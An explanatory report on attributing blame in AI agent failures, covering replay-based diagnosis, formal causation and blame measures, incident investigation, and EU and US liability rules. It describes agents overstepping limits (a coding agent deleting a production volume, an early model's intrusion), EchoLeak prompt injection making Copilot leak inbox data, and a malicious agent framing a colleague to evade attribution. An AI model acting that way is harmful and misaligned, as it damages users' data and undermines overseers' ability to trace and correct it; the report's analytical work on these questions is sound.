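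Omissions matter especially for partial information, because an agent that never checks a fact leaves no faulty check in the log. In ReplayRCA, 419 of the 792 valid diagnoses made the agent read something it had skipped, such as a document or an order. These corrections averaged 41 points, compared with 47 for those that redid a faulty operation. In 17 of the 33 failures involving images, the agent hadn't opened any image. Models that couldn't read images could still repair such runs by telling the agent to look at them. Blaming an agent for a skipped check requires arguing that the check was worth making, and the log alone may not show whether it was.

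Like the but-for test, a strict single-step test can miss two mistakes that would each produce a wrong outcome alone. If the search agent reports the wrong percentage and the payment agent adds a zero to every refund, correcting either mistake alone still leaves the payment wrong, so neither counts as decisive. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such cases with the Shapley value, which divides credit among steps according to their average contribution when combined with others. The method has so far been validated only on synthetic examples, and the shares it gives measure influence on the outcome, not fault.

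### Reruns vary by chance

An agent may succeed on a second attempt even if nobody has corrected anything. ReplayRCA also restored runs at randomly chosen steps and repeated the agent's own action, and the agent then succeeded in 27.7% of continuations. At that rate, a correction with no effect would appear to work in more than one rerun in four, but it would appear to work in all five of five reruns only about once in 600 cases. A single successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that the changed step caused the failure.

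Failures don't reliably repeat. When Luan and colleagues reran their failed tasks from the beginning, with the model's randomness setting at zero, the same failure recurred 68% of the time. Replaying the recorded results up to a chosen point and continuing from there raised that rate to 81%.

A restored copy of a situation may differ from the original in ways that are hard to see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 situations in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed rule instead of a language model to choose the actions, so only the environment could vary. Copies of the same situation always agreed with one another, but when tools failed 20% of the time, the copies differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 cases. The saved state had left out the current position of the random number generator, and adding it removed every difference. An investigator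 who compared only the copies would have thought the replay was exact. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore separates the question of which reconstructed situations are fit for analysis from the question of how accurate the attribution is.

Because of this randomness, a step can be more or less decisive. If correcting a step raises the success rate from 20% to 100%, that suggests the step was a serious mistake, but the agent would sometimes have recovered from it anyway. The diagnosing model's answers also vary. When Canale and Soulis asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna about the same failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time. A second diagnosis might therefore lead a company to blame a different decision.

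### Causes outside the log

Under Who&When's definition, only an agent and a step can be blamed for a failure. That excludes the employee who left the shop's old policy in the document store and the search tool that ranked it first. Zhang and colleagues' experts did look into such causes. When an agent failed to find something on the web, they visited the sites to check whether the information was there. The answer matters a great deal for blame, but a score for naming the right agent and step doesn't reflect it.

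Rerunning alone doesn't fix this. Making the search agent open a second document may fully repair that run, but withdrawing the old policy would also protect every later run. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an effective intervention may not target the earliest cause. Likewise, a log of the PocketOS deletion could show the agent finding a token, but not why Railway let a token created for managing domains delete volumes.

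The problem grows when agents carry material from one task to the next. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that save memories, tools and workflow rules for later use, so that "past events become future causes". If the coordinator had saved the 20% rule while it was still correct and retrieved it a month later, the log of the failed run would contain only the retrieval. In *ChainSWE* (2026), another experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each began with a correct version of the program, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs. Inherited problems accounted for 48% of the later failures, and someone who read only the log of the last repair might mistake them for that agent's own errors.

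*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) presents ContextEvo, which tries to separate an agent's mistakes from faults in the information its software gives it. The system checks whether the necessary information was missing, degraded, buried among other text or mixed with misleading material. If the log doesn't show this, ContextEvo reruns the decision with edited context to see whether the agent chooses differently. For the shop, such a test could show that the search agent would have rejected the old policy if its date had been visible, but someone would still have to find out why the date was missing.

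## A definition of blame that depends on what the agent knew

An agent can take the decisive step in a failure and still have made the best choice its information allowed. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), measure the two separately. An agent's *degree of responsibility* is how critical its act was to the outcome, and its *degree of blame* is the average of that figure over the situations it considered possible before it acted. Both terms are narrower than in everyday speech because they leave out the agent's intentions and alternative actions, which Chockler and Halpern agree a moral judgement would need.

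### When two causes coincide

Both measures start from a *structural causal model*, a set of variables with equations that fix the value of each variable from the values of others. Suppose that agents A and B can both delete the same volume. The variable A is 1 if agent A sends the delete command and 0 if it doesn't, B works the same way, and L is 1 if the data are lost:

L = 1 if A = 1 or B = 1

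An investigator works out what would have happened otherwise by setting one variable by hand and recalculating whatever depends on it. If both agents send the command at the same moment, setting either agent's variable to 0 leaves L at 1, so neither command counts as a cause under the but-for test.

Halpern and Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, handled this by applying the but-for test under a *contingency*, a hypothetical change in the other variables. If B had not sent its command, the loss would have depended on A's. A's command is therefore an *actual cause* of the loss, and by the same reasoning, so is B's.

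So far, the definition counts too many acts as causes. If A's command arrives first, B's finds nothing left to delete. B's command then does no harm, but the loss would have depended on it if A had sent nothing. To exclude B, the model needs two more variables, which record whether A's command deleted the volume and whether B's did. The definition then also requires that, under the contingency, the act still produces the outcome even if the investigator resets any of the steps between the act and the outcome to what actually happened. B's command fails this condition because the data survive when the investigator removes A's command, keeps B's, and resets "B's command deleted the volume" to its actual value of 0.

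Halpern later revised the definition so that a contingency can hold other variables only at their actual values. Under the revised definition, two simultaneous commands are each part of one joint cause.

### Counting the changes

An act that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. For a cause, the degree is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. Each of the two simultaneous delete commands gets 1/2, because one other command has to go before either becomes decisive.

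Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before one voter's switch would reverse it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters is decisive and has a degree of 1, while the five losing voters have a degree of 0. In a 1,001–0 win, each voter's degree falls to 1/501.

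The six winning voters' degrees add up to 6, so the degrees are not shares of a whole. They also don't translate directly into compensation. If two children's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same time and either would have broken it, each child has a degree of 1/2. But under the American rule of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the whole $100 from one child if the other has no money.

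An engineer may want low degrees. If a company keeps three independent copies of its data and any two can fail without loss, each copy has a degree of 1/3 for the data's survival. If all three copies are on one volume, that volume has a degree of 1.

### From responsibility to blame

The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. For the degree of blame, one lists the situations that the agent considered possible before acting, works out the act's responsibility in each, and weights it by the agent's probability:

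degree of blame = Σ Pr(s) × responsibility of the act in situation s

Suppose an agent deletes a volume that also holds the backups, and the data are lost. Either keeping the volume or storing the backups elsewhere would have saved the data, so the deletion and the placement of the backups each have a degree of responsibility of 1. But the agent had thought there was only a 2% chance (an invented figure) that the backups were on that volume. In the other 98% of cases, the deletion would have done no harm, so the agent's degree of blame is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0, or 0.02.

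The provider documents where the backups are. An agent that had read the documentation would have put the chance at, say, 99%, allowing for the page being out of date. If it had deleted the volume anyway, its degree of blame would have been 0.99.

The provider chose to place the backups on the volume without knowing whether anyone would delete that volume. If the provider believed each customer had a 1% chance of wrongly deleting a volume, its blame for this customer's loss is 0.01. But the same decision covered 1,000 customers. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one loses data is above 99.99%. A different decision by the provider would have prevented every such loss.

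| Act | Outcome | Belief used | Degree of blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent deletes the volume | This customer loses data | The agent's own | 0.02 |
| Agent deletes the volume | This customer loses data | After reading the documentation | 0.99 |
| Provider puts backups on the volume | This customer loses data | The provider's own | 0.01 |
| Provider puts backups on the volume | At least one of 1,000 customers loses data | The provider's own | almost 1 |

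The provider couldn't have predicted which customer would lose data, but it could have been nearly certain that some customer would. A complaint about a single loss doesn't show this, so people who design systems for many users will usually seem less to blame than they should when each case is judged separately.

An agent's degree of blame can also be very different from its degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. After they all fire, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

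An agent can decide badly and still have a low degree of blame. With the payoffs used earlier for deleting a volume (+10 if deletion is harmless and −10,000 if it isn't), deleting at a 2% risk of harm has an expected value of about −190, while checking first has an expected value of about +9. An agent that deletes without checking has chosen badly even by its own estimate of the risk, but its degree of blame is only 0.02. The formula includes the probability of the harm but not its size, so at the same risk, deleting holiday photos would carry the same degree of blame as deleting a hospital's records.

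### Which belief counts

The deletion's degree of blame is 0.02 or 0.99 on the same facts, depending on which belief is used, so a dispute about the agent's blame is a dispute about which belief to use. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. If the doctor had never considered that the drug could kill, his degree of blame is 0. A lawyer would answer that the danger was well documented, and that the doctor should have known of it and checked the patient's blood pressure. His blame is high if it is calculated from the belief he would then have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the example of a drunk driver who sincerely thinks he is safe to drive. Few people would want to judge him by his own estimate of the risk. Their definition accepts whichever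 probabilities seem appropriate, so whoever applies it has to choose them.

Legal theories have also used a third belief, the one the agent has after the event. Using it to judge a decision is a mistake because it introduces hindsight bias: the agent learns from the loss where the backups were, so almost any agent would get a blame near 1. It can still help to set compensation. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a farmer's insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs $300. Once the neighbour is ill, there is a one in three chance that he would have stayed well without the spraying, so the farmer's blame is 1/3 and the damage is $100.

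The value of information at least partly determines what an AI agent should have known, which is whatever was worth looking up. At a 2% risk, reading a page of documentation was well worth the effort, so 0.99 is the fairer figure. An agent with good evidence that the risk was 1 in 100,000 would have had no reason to read the page and should be judged by that estimate.

This assumes that the page existed and that the agent could open it. If the provider had published nothing, a careful agent would still have believed 2%. The model can include this with a variable for whether the provider gave a warning. If the agent would have stopped when warned, the missing warning is a cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, and the provider's blame for it depends on how likely it thought such a case was. The same calculation applies to a deployer that blocked the agent's access to the documentation.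 (In the PocketOS incident, Railway's documentation did mention the loss of backups.)

In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018), Naumov and Tao base blame on what the agent knew instead of on probabilities. They argue that an agent is to blame for an outcome only if it knew how to prevent it. An agent that has to delete one of two volumes, and can't tell which holds live data, isn't to blame for deleting the live one, because it didn't know which choice was safe. If it could also have left both alone, it knew a way to prevent the loss and is to blame, however unlikely it thought the loss was. That seems too strict for everyday work, in which nearly every action carries some small risk that doing nothing would avoid.

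### What the alternative would have cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the act with what else the agent could have done. Let δ be how much more likely the agent thought the bad outcome was under its act than under an alternative, and let c be the extra cost of the alternative, counted as zero if there is none. The *degree of blameworthiness* relative to that alternative is

δ × (N − c)/N

and the overall degree is the highest figure that any alternative gives. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less cost excuses. They motivate this with Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Doing so would certainly have made the difference, yet people don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death.

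Suppose N is 100 and the disk is nearly full, so leaving the volume alone would stop a service, at a cost of 90. If checking the backups has a cost of 1, an agent that deletes the volume at a 2% risk has a blameworthiness of 0.02 × 99/100, or about 0.02. If checking has a cost of 80, because someone has to halt other work, the blameworthiness drops to 0.004. If we instead use the belief the agent should have had, the two figures are 0.98 and 0.198. A deployer that makes checking difficult therefore lowers its agent's blameworthiness, and should itself be held responsible for that.

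Nothing in the theory fixes N. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the weight of cost "somewhat subjective" and expect it to vary with the situation.

The formula also goes wrong when harm seems inevitable. If each marksman in a firing squad is certain that the others will shoot, none of them thinks his own shot makes the death more likely, so δ is zero for all of them and nobody is blameworthy. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, finds this unacceptable and adds a second test. An agent that can't make the outcome less likely is still responsible if it could have made itself less likely to be the cause. Under this test, two agents that each delete the same volume because the other is about to do so would both be responsible.

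### Several agents with partial views

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) combines these definitions with the model of partial information from the start of this report. The model now has several agents, each with its own observations and *information state*, which is whatever the agent bases its next action on.

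They show that the revised Halpern–Pearl definition can blame the wrong agent when one agent reacts to another. A bodyguard puts an antidote into the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If one holds the assassin's choice of wine fixed and moves the antidote to the wine, the victim lives, so the definition counts the bodyguard's action as a cause of the death. But the assassin would have seen the change and poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard couldn't have prevented the death.

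Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add two requirements. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined situation as in the real one. The cause and its contingency together must also be as small as possible, which excludes the bodyguard because the assassin's action is sufficient to explain the death. In most of the simulated card games with 12 actions in total, two or more actions violated the information requirement under the Halpern–Pearl definition. When both problems were corrected, the maximum total change in the players' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the attribution method.

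They also found that an agent could lower its own degree of responsibility by being prepared to try again. An assassin who poisons the water and would have done nothing more gets a degree of 1. One who would have tried again if the first attempt hadn't happened gets 1/2, because two actions would have to change for the victim to survive. Agents that retry after a failure are common, and it would be absurd to hold them less responsible for it. In the corrected version, an agent's own further attempts don't lower its degree, and both assassins get 1.

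Finding all the causes in a long run takes a lot of computation. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to look for them.

A different problem arises when many agents each contribute a little to a bad outcome. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so his own catch makes almost no difference and his blameworthiness is close to zero, although together they destroyed the stock. Friedenberg and Halpern first calculate the group's blameworthiness from how hard it would have been for the fishermen to coordinate. They then divide it with the Shapley value, according to how much each member adds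 to the blameworthiness of the groups he could join. If coordination was easy and the fishermen are interchangeable, each has a blameworthiness of about 1/100. If coordination was very hard, for example because no two of them spoke the same language, the group has little blameworthiness to divide.

A hundred repair agents that overload a shared database are in a similar position, except that the company running them could have given them a way to coordinate. If the company could easily have done this by itself, and the agents couldn't have done it without the company, the Shapley value assigns all of the blame to the company.

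*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) applies degrees of responsibility to AI incidents. Every agent signs its messages and cites the messages it is acting on. After an incident, the software discards commands that never took effect, calculates degrees of responsibility for the rest, and reruns the events to confirm that removing a reported cause would have reduced the risk of the outcome. It can also count an omission, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt.

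Du and Chen show why such degrees shouldn't serve as verdicts. A malicious agent can follow the rule "if this colleague's message arrives, cite it and send the harmful command; otherwise behave". The innocent colleague's message then passes the but-for test with a degree of 1. Du and Chen therefore call an agent culpable only if it also broke a duty that somebody had registered beforehand. This protects agents that follow the rules, but it makes blame depend on what someone thought to prohibit rather than on what the agent knew. The protection also assumes that agents influence one another only through recorded messages and that nobody steals a signing key. The system recovered the correct responsibilities exactly on a benchmark of accident scenarios, but Du and Chen built that benchmark themselves and wrote the correct answers into it.

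### Whose model, and whose probabilities

Whoever chooses the variables can influence the result. In the backup example, the provider's decision was a cause because the model had a variable for it. A provider that describes the location of the backups as a fixed background condition leaves the deletion as the only possible cause. A subtler choice is which contingencies to allow. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, two children with perfect aim throw rocks at a bottle, and the first rock to arrive breaks it. The child who threw that rock has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the modeller allows a contingency in which the other child throws and misses, and 1/2 if the modeller rules this out.

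People who agree on the variables can still disagree about what caused an outcome, because there are competing definitions of cause. Beckers describes a case in which A loads a gun for B, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots and kills a prisoner only because B didn't. Under the revised Halpern–Pearl definition, A's loading of the gun is part of a cause of the death. Beckers rejects this result and proposes another definition. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that when chance plays a part, several models can fit the same observed probabilities but imply different answers about what would have happened otherwise.

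Supporters of the approach can reply that people who argue about incidents in ordinary language also choose what to treat as background, but don't write it down. With a formal model, the provider's opponent can see that a variable is missing, add it and recalculate. This helps if both sides have access to the model, but not if one company builds it and publishes only the scores.

The probabilities are harder to defend. Asking a language model for them is unreliable, as Claude Mythos 5 showed when it lowered its estimate under questioning in Anthropic's replay. This uncertainty is acceptable when the two beliefs are far apart. Any belief between 0.5% and 5% about the backups gives a blame far below the 0.99 that follows from the documentation, so we can still conclude that the agent should have read it. When the two beliefs are close, the calculation looks more precise than the evidence justifies.

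Judging an agent by what it believed also rewards deliberate ignorance, since a company that never tests its agents can sincerely think them harmless. Blaming an agent for the earlier decision not to look doesn't solve this by itself. The agent that skipped the documentation thought there was a 2% chance that reading it would matter, so its blame for that decision is again only 0.02. Solving this requires a standard from outside the agent's own beliefs.

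*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) judges a party by what a "reasonably informed actor" in its role should have foreseen, so that nobody can escape responsibility through poor documentation or testing. A party's responsibility is proportional to its causal contribution if the harm was foreseeable, and zero if it wasn't. Treating foreseeability as all or nothing loses the gradation that made the degree of blame informative. The test also works better for companies than for AI agents. Doctors have professional standards for what they should have read, but no comparable standard exists yet for a coding agent.

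### Whether a machine can be blamed

The formula for blame uses only a set of situations, their probabilities and an act, so one can apply it to a language model, a company or a simple program. The result doesn't show that any of them can deserve blame.

Beckers thinks that a modest form of responsibility can apply to current AI systems. Philosophers normally require a responsible agent to have had control over its action, which leads to long disputes about free will. For an AI system, Beckers considers it enough that the action resulted from the correct operation of its program. He treats this responsibility as a precondition for blame, which would also require weighing how bad the outcome was and what would have been lost by avoiding it.

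*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes one model of legal liability based on intention and culpability and another based on risk and negligence. The first is stricter, requiring that the agent "had a free and voluntary choice" and actually knew the facts. Many people would deny that any machine has such a choice. The second requires only that the agent caused the damage and should have avoided reasonably foreseeable consequences, and an AI agent could in principle fail to avoid them. But negligence law exists largely to make someone pay or take more care, and an AI agent has no money. Retraining might make it more careful, but its developer would have to do that.

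Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by assigning responsibility only to people and organisations. They link each component, such as a model or a tool, to whoever developed, deployed or maintained it, and assign any remaining responsibility to institutions that could have closed the gap. Because their figures must add up to 1, leaving the agent out also prevents responsibility from being shifted onto it from the companies behind it.

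Chockler and Halpern's degrees of blame don't have this problem, because they don't have to add up to a fixed total. An investigator can give the agent 0.99 for deleting a volume whose documentation it should have read, without changing the provider's figure for putting the backups there. The agent's figure is best read as an assessment of its decision, useful to whoever has to improve the agent, and not as a reason to ask less of the provider.

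## How an agent incident should be investigated

To calculate an agent's degree of blame, an investigator must know what the agent saw and what it could have looked up. PocketOS and Amazon did not publish the logs from their incidents, so outsiders never learned this about the agents involved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies which records an investigator needs and which explanations each record can test.

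### Three kinds of factor

The approach comes from aviation, where investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. It sorts causes into four levels. The first, and closest to the crash, is the unsafe act, such as a pilot's slip. The second is the conditions that made the slip more likely, such as fog. The third is poor supervision, such as a manager planning an inappropriate flight, and the fourth is the airline's processes. An investigator who has found the pilot's mistake still has three levels to examine, which makes it harder to stop at the first person who can be blamed.

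For AI agents, Ezell and colleagues instead use three kinds of factor. *System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same across uses, such as its training, scaffolding and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). A fault in one of these can affect every user at once. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI suspected that the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial.

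*Contextual factors* are specific to a particular use of the agent, such as the task, the tools and the available information. For example, a customer-support agent may normally look up a customer's orders but give generic advice once it reaches its lookup limit. The agent is the same in both cases, so an investigator who examined only the agent would find nothing wrong.

*Cognitive errors* are the closest to the harm, and usually result from the other two kinds of factor. Ezell and colleagues distinguish four, using the example of a coding assistant that has to add payments through the company Stripe to a web application:

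- *Observation*: the assistant overlooks a route that already exists in the code and plans a duplicate.
- *Understanding*: it misunderstands what a subscription is, so it doesn't write code to charge customers repeatedly.
- *Decision-making*: it builds its own form for card details, although Stripe's ready-made form is safer.
- *Action execution*: it has a sound plan but writes code that doesn't handle errors.

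These labels describe flaws in an agent's behavior and don't imply a human-like mind. They only partly match the earlier distinction between false beliefs, bad choices and wrong goals. Errors of observation and understanding both produce false beliefs, but "decision-making" covers both weighing a risk badly and pursuing the wrong goal. Those two need different remedies, so an investigator should record which one occurred.

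### Which records test which explanation

Ezell and colleagues ask for three groups of records: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. The table simplifies their list.

| Record | Factors it can test |
| --- | --- |
| User's instructions, web pages and other outside text | Contextual |
| Tool versions, permissions, state and errors | Contextual |
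| System prompt, scaffolding logs, documentation, change logs | System |
| Reasoning text, responses, actions and timestamps | All three |
| Exact model version and settings, access to the model | All three, mainly by reconstructing the incident |

Only the last two rows are relevant to cognitive errors. Reasoning text may omit the reason for a choice, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, and people and models often blame the wrong step when they read long logs. An investigator who wants to know why an agent misread something will therefore often have to rerun the agent with the same model version and inputs. If the developer has since updated the model, a rerun may be weak evidence about the original decision.

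Public facts can establish some of the factors behind an agent incident, as they do for EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers discovered that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot, which had access to the user's inbox, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. The malicious email was a contextual factor, and the failure of Copilot's filters to stop either the instructions or the leak was, broadly, a system factor.

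Without the logs and the details of the fix, outsiders can't tell which cognitive error led Copilot to follow the hidden text, or how much of the risk remains. Copilot may have mistaken the text for a request from its user, which would be an error of understanding. Or it may have identified the text as malicious and complied anyway, which would be an error of decision-making. Teaching the model to recognise where a request comes from would help in the first case but not the second.

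### Classifying the wiki outage

In Amazon's wiki outage, an engineer followed advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated page. Ezell and colleagues list outdated information as a contextual factor, so that part of the incident is easy to classify. But Amazon's short account fits at least six explanations of why the tool relied on the page.

| Possible explanation | Category | Evidence that would test it |
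| --- | --- | --- |
| The page gave no sign of its age | Contextual | The page as it stood that day |
| The software removed the date before the model read the page | System | The page compared with the text the model received |
| The model received the date but overlooked it | Observation | A rerun with the date made prominent |
| The model took account of the date but assumed that nothing had changed | Understanding | The reasoning text, or a rerun with a note that the system had changed |
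| The model identified the page as possibly obsolete but gave the advice without a warning | Decision-making | The reasoning text compared with the answer |
| The model planned to include a warning but left it out | Action execution | The planned answer compared with the final one |

The second explanation shows how the categories can overlap. Removing the date is a fault in the scaffolding, which makes it a system factor. But it also leaves the model with an undated page, and poor information is a contextual factor. Ezell and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent's reward function is part of the system but expresses a goal that comes from the task. They advise choosing whichever category helps most in finding a remedy.

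That advice is sensible within one company but could cause disputes between two. A system factor usually points to the developer and a contextual one to the deployer, so each has a reason to prefer the category that implicates the other. Amazon ran both the tool and the wiki, but a company that had bought the tool might argue with the vendor over the category. It would be better to record that the software removed the date and who could have changed that behavior, and to treat the category as secondary.

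The framework also has no obvious place for much of what Amazon described. The engineer, not the tool, decided to follow the advice, nobody had updated the page, and Amazon's systems let one mistake spread further than it should have. The two upper levels of the aviation system, supervision and organisation, would cover these facts, so investigators of agent incidents should probably keep both levels.

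### What incident collections leave out

A single investigation can't show how common a cause is. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor gather incidents from many companies, but they rely largely on news articles, so they rarely have logs or system details. According to Ezell and colleagues, the AI Incident Database attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". Its sources could not show whether, for instance, the developer's instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers had caused the bias.

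Broad categories can also hide differences that matter for prevention. Ezell and colleagues describe two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A database could record both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause. The OECD's entries on PocketOS, Kiro and OpenClaw have a related problem, because each attributed the harm to the agent's own decision or malfunction when the published evidence left other explanations open.

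News coverage also affects which incidents enter a database. Suppose agents cause 1,000 incidents in a year, of which 900 are dull (a wrong setting, an old document) and 100 are dramatic. If journalists report 1% of the dull ones and 30% of the dramatic ones, a database based on their reports will contain 9 dull incidents and 30 dramatic ones. Dramatic incidents would make up 77% of the database but only 10% of all incidents. These numbers are invented, but any collection based on news will have some bias of this kind. Failures from partial information are often dull, so they will probably be underrepresented.

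METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has a narrower subject but better evidence for some of its cases, including transcripts from METR's own tests. In June 2026 it contained 44 incidents. METR took 18 from its own evaluations and 24 from public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. Of the public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Nearly half of the catalogue therefore comes from Anthropic, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more. The catalogue can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because METR chose its own 18 incidents as the most interesting of a larger number.

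METR's catalogue includes only steps that were "clearly against the user's intention", which excludes most honest mistakes. A tool that gives bad advice because it relied on an old page doesn't qualify, and neither does the PocketOS deletion if the agent mistook the volume for part of staging. The catalogue is useful for studying agents that knowingly exceed their instructions, but anyone who treated it as a sample of all agent failures would greatly overestimate how often agents deceive their users.

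According to METR, none of the 44 agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This is encouraging for investigators who depend on logs, but an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

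### Reporting duties

Regulators can demand records that journalists can't get. The EU's AI Act sets separate reporting duties for providers of high-risk AI systems (Article 73) and providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk" (Article 55). Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The draft defines malfunctions broadly. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists downtime and unexpected behaviour among the examples, so the harm requirement is the main limit on what companies must report.

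Article 73 of the EU AI Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*) normally gives a provider at most 15 days to report an incident, but only 10 days after a death and 2 days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first, but it must investigate without delay. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule matters for AI agents because changing a system prompt takes minutes and can make the original failure impossible to reproduce.

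The 15 days begin when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a company that never searches its logs won't miss the deadline. Even a company that does search may take months to find an incident. In its first review, Anthropic missed the January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and it disclosed the intrusion in September.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since late July 2026, postpones the main high-risk rules, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed fields, such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 73 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so the duty seems unlikely to have much practical effect before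 December 2027. Even after that, it would probably not cover a coding agent that deletes a car-rental company's database, since ordinary software development is not one of the listed fields.

The duty for general-purpose models is already in effect, and the National Law Review notes that the Omnibus didn't delay it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the deadlines, which follow the Act's voluntary Code of Practice: two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Developers must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Ezell and colleagues note that a draft of the Code required a "root cause analysis", but the EU had not explained how to do one or what information to use.

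US states have their own rules. California's 2025 frontier AI law, for example, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so an ordinary database deletion would not count.

### How the law attributes an agent's act

Reporting an incident leaves open who pays for the damage, and one possible basis for deciding that is agency law. Under agency law, an employer, for example, is bound by a contract that an employee was authorised to make. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the standard American definition, in which one person agrees that another person will act on their behalf and under their control. Software is not a legal person, so an AI agent doesn't fit the definition. Desai and Riedl argue against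 stretching it, and use agency law as a list of problems that engineers should prevent, such as agents exceeding their authority. Their main tool is the API through which an agent reaches other systems, since an API can reject a request whatever the agent has decided. This protection works only if someone has set the limits properly. At PocketOS, Railway's API accepted a deletion request made with a token created for managing domains.

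A court can also ignore the status of the software and ask whether the company behind it was careful. In a case that Desai and Riedl mention, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, although another page of the airline's website gave the correct policy. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay for negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the passenger had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

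The passenger could easily have checked the policy, but nothing suggested that he needed to, and the airline controlled both pages. The engineer who followed the wiki advice was in a somewhat similar position, although companies may expect more checking from engineers than from customers. The decision is a limited precedent because it came from a small-claims tribunal and concerned a chatbot that gave information, not an agent that took action.

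For negligence, American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was on board. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. This is the earlier value-of-information calculation, except that the law applies it to a person or company. At a risk of 1 in 2,000, P × L for the deleted volume is 5 and the check costs 1, so skipping it is careless. If a company's agents delete 1,000 volumes a year at that risk, the expected annual loss is 5,000, and the company should have bought any safeguard that would prevent this loss for less.

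The injured party must still prove that the carelessness caused the harm. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) reports that many scholars think existing liability law can't cope, because AI models are too opaque and unpredictable for ordinary ideas of causation. Herbosch calls this view technological exceptionalism. The incidents suggest that causation is often easier to prove than it looks. An investigator doesn't need to understand how a model works internally to show that a token with narrower permissions or a delayed deletion would have prevented the loss at PocketOS. It is much harder to show that a better-trained model would have checked first.

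Courts have not yet settled how to divide liability when an agent deletes a company's database. A brief from the ACM, a professional society for computing, found no case law on whether the model's provider, the deploying company or the user is responsible, according to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*. The answer may also vary by US state, since tort and agency law differ between them (*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, 2025).

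A policy brief from interface proposes shifting responsibility towards developers as agents become more autonomous, much as British law does for self-driving cars. This makes sense when control shifts from users to developers. But the deployer of a highly autonomous coding agent still decides which credentials the agent can access, and a rule based only on autonomy would give the deployer less reason to restrict that access.

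### Privacy, trade secrets and access

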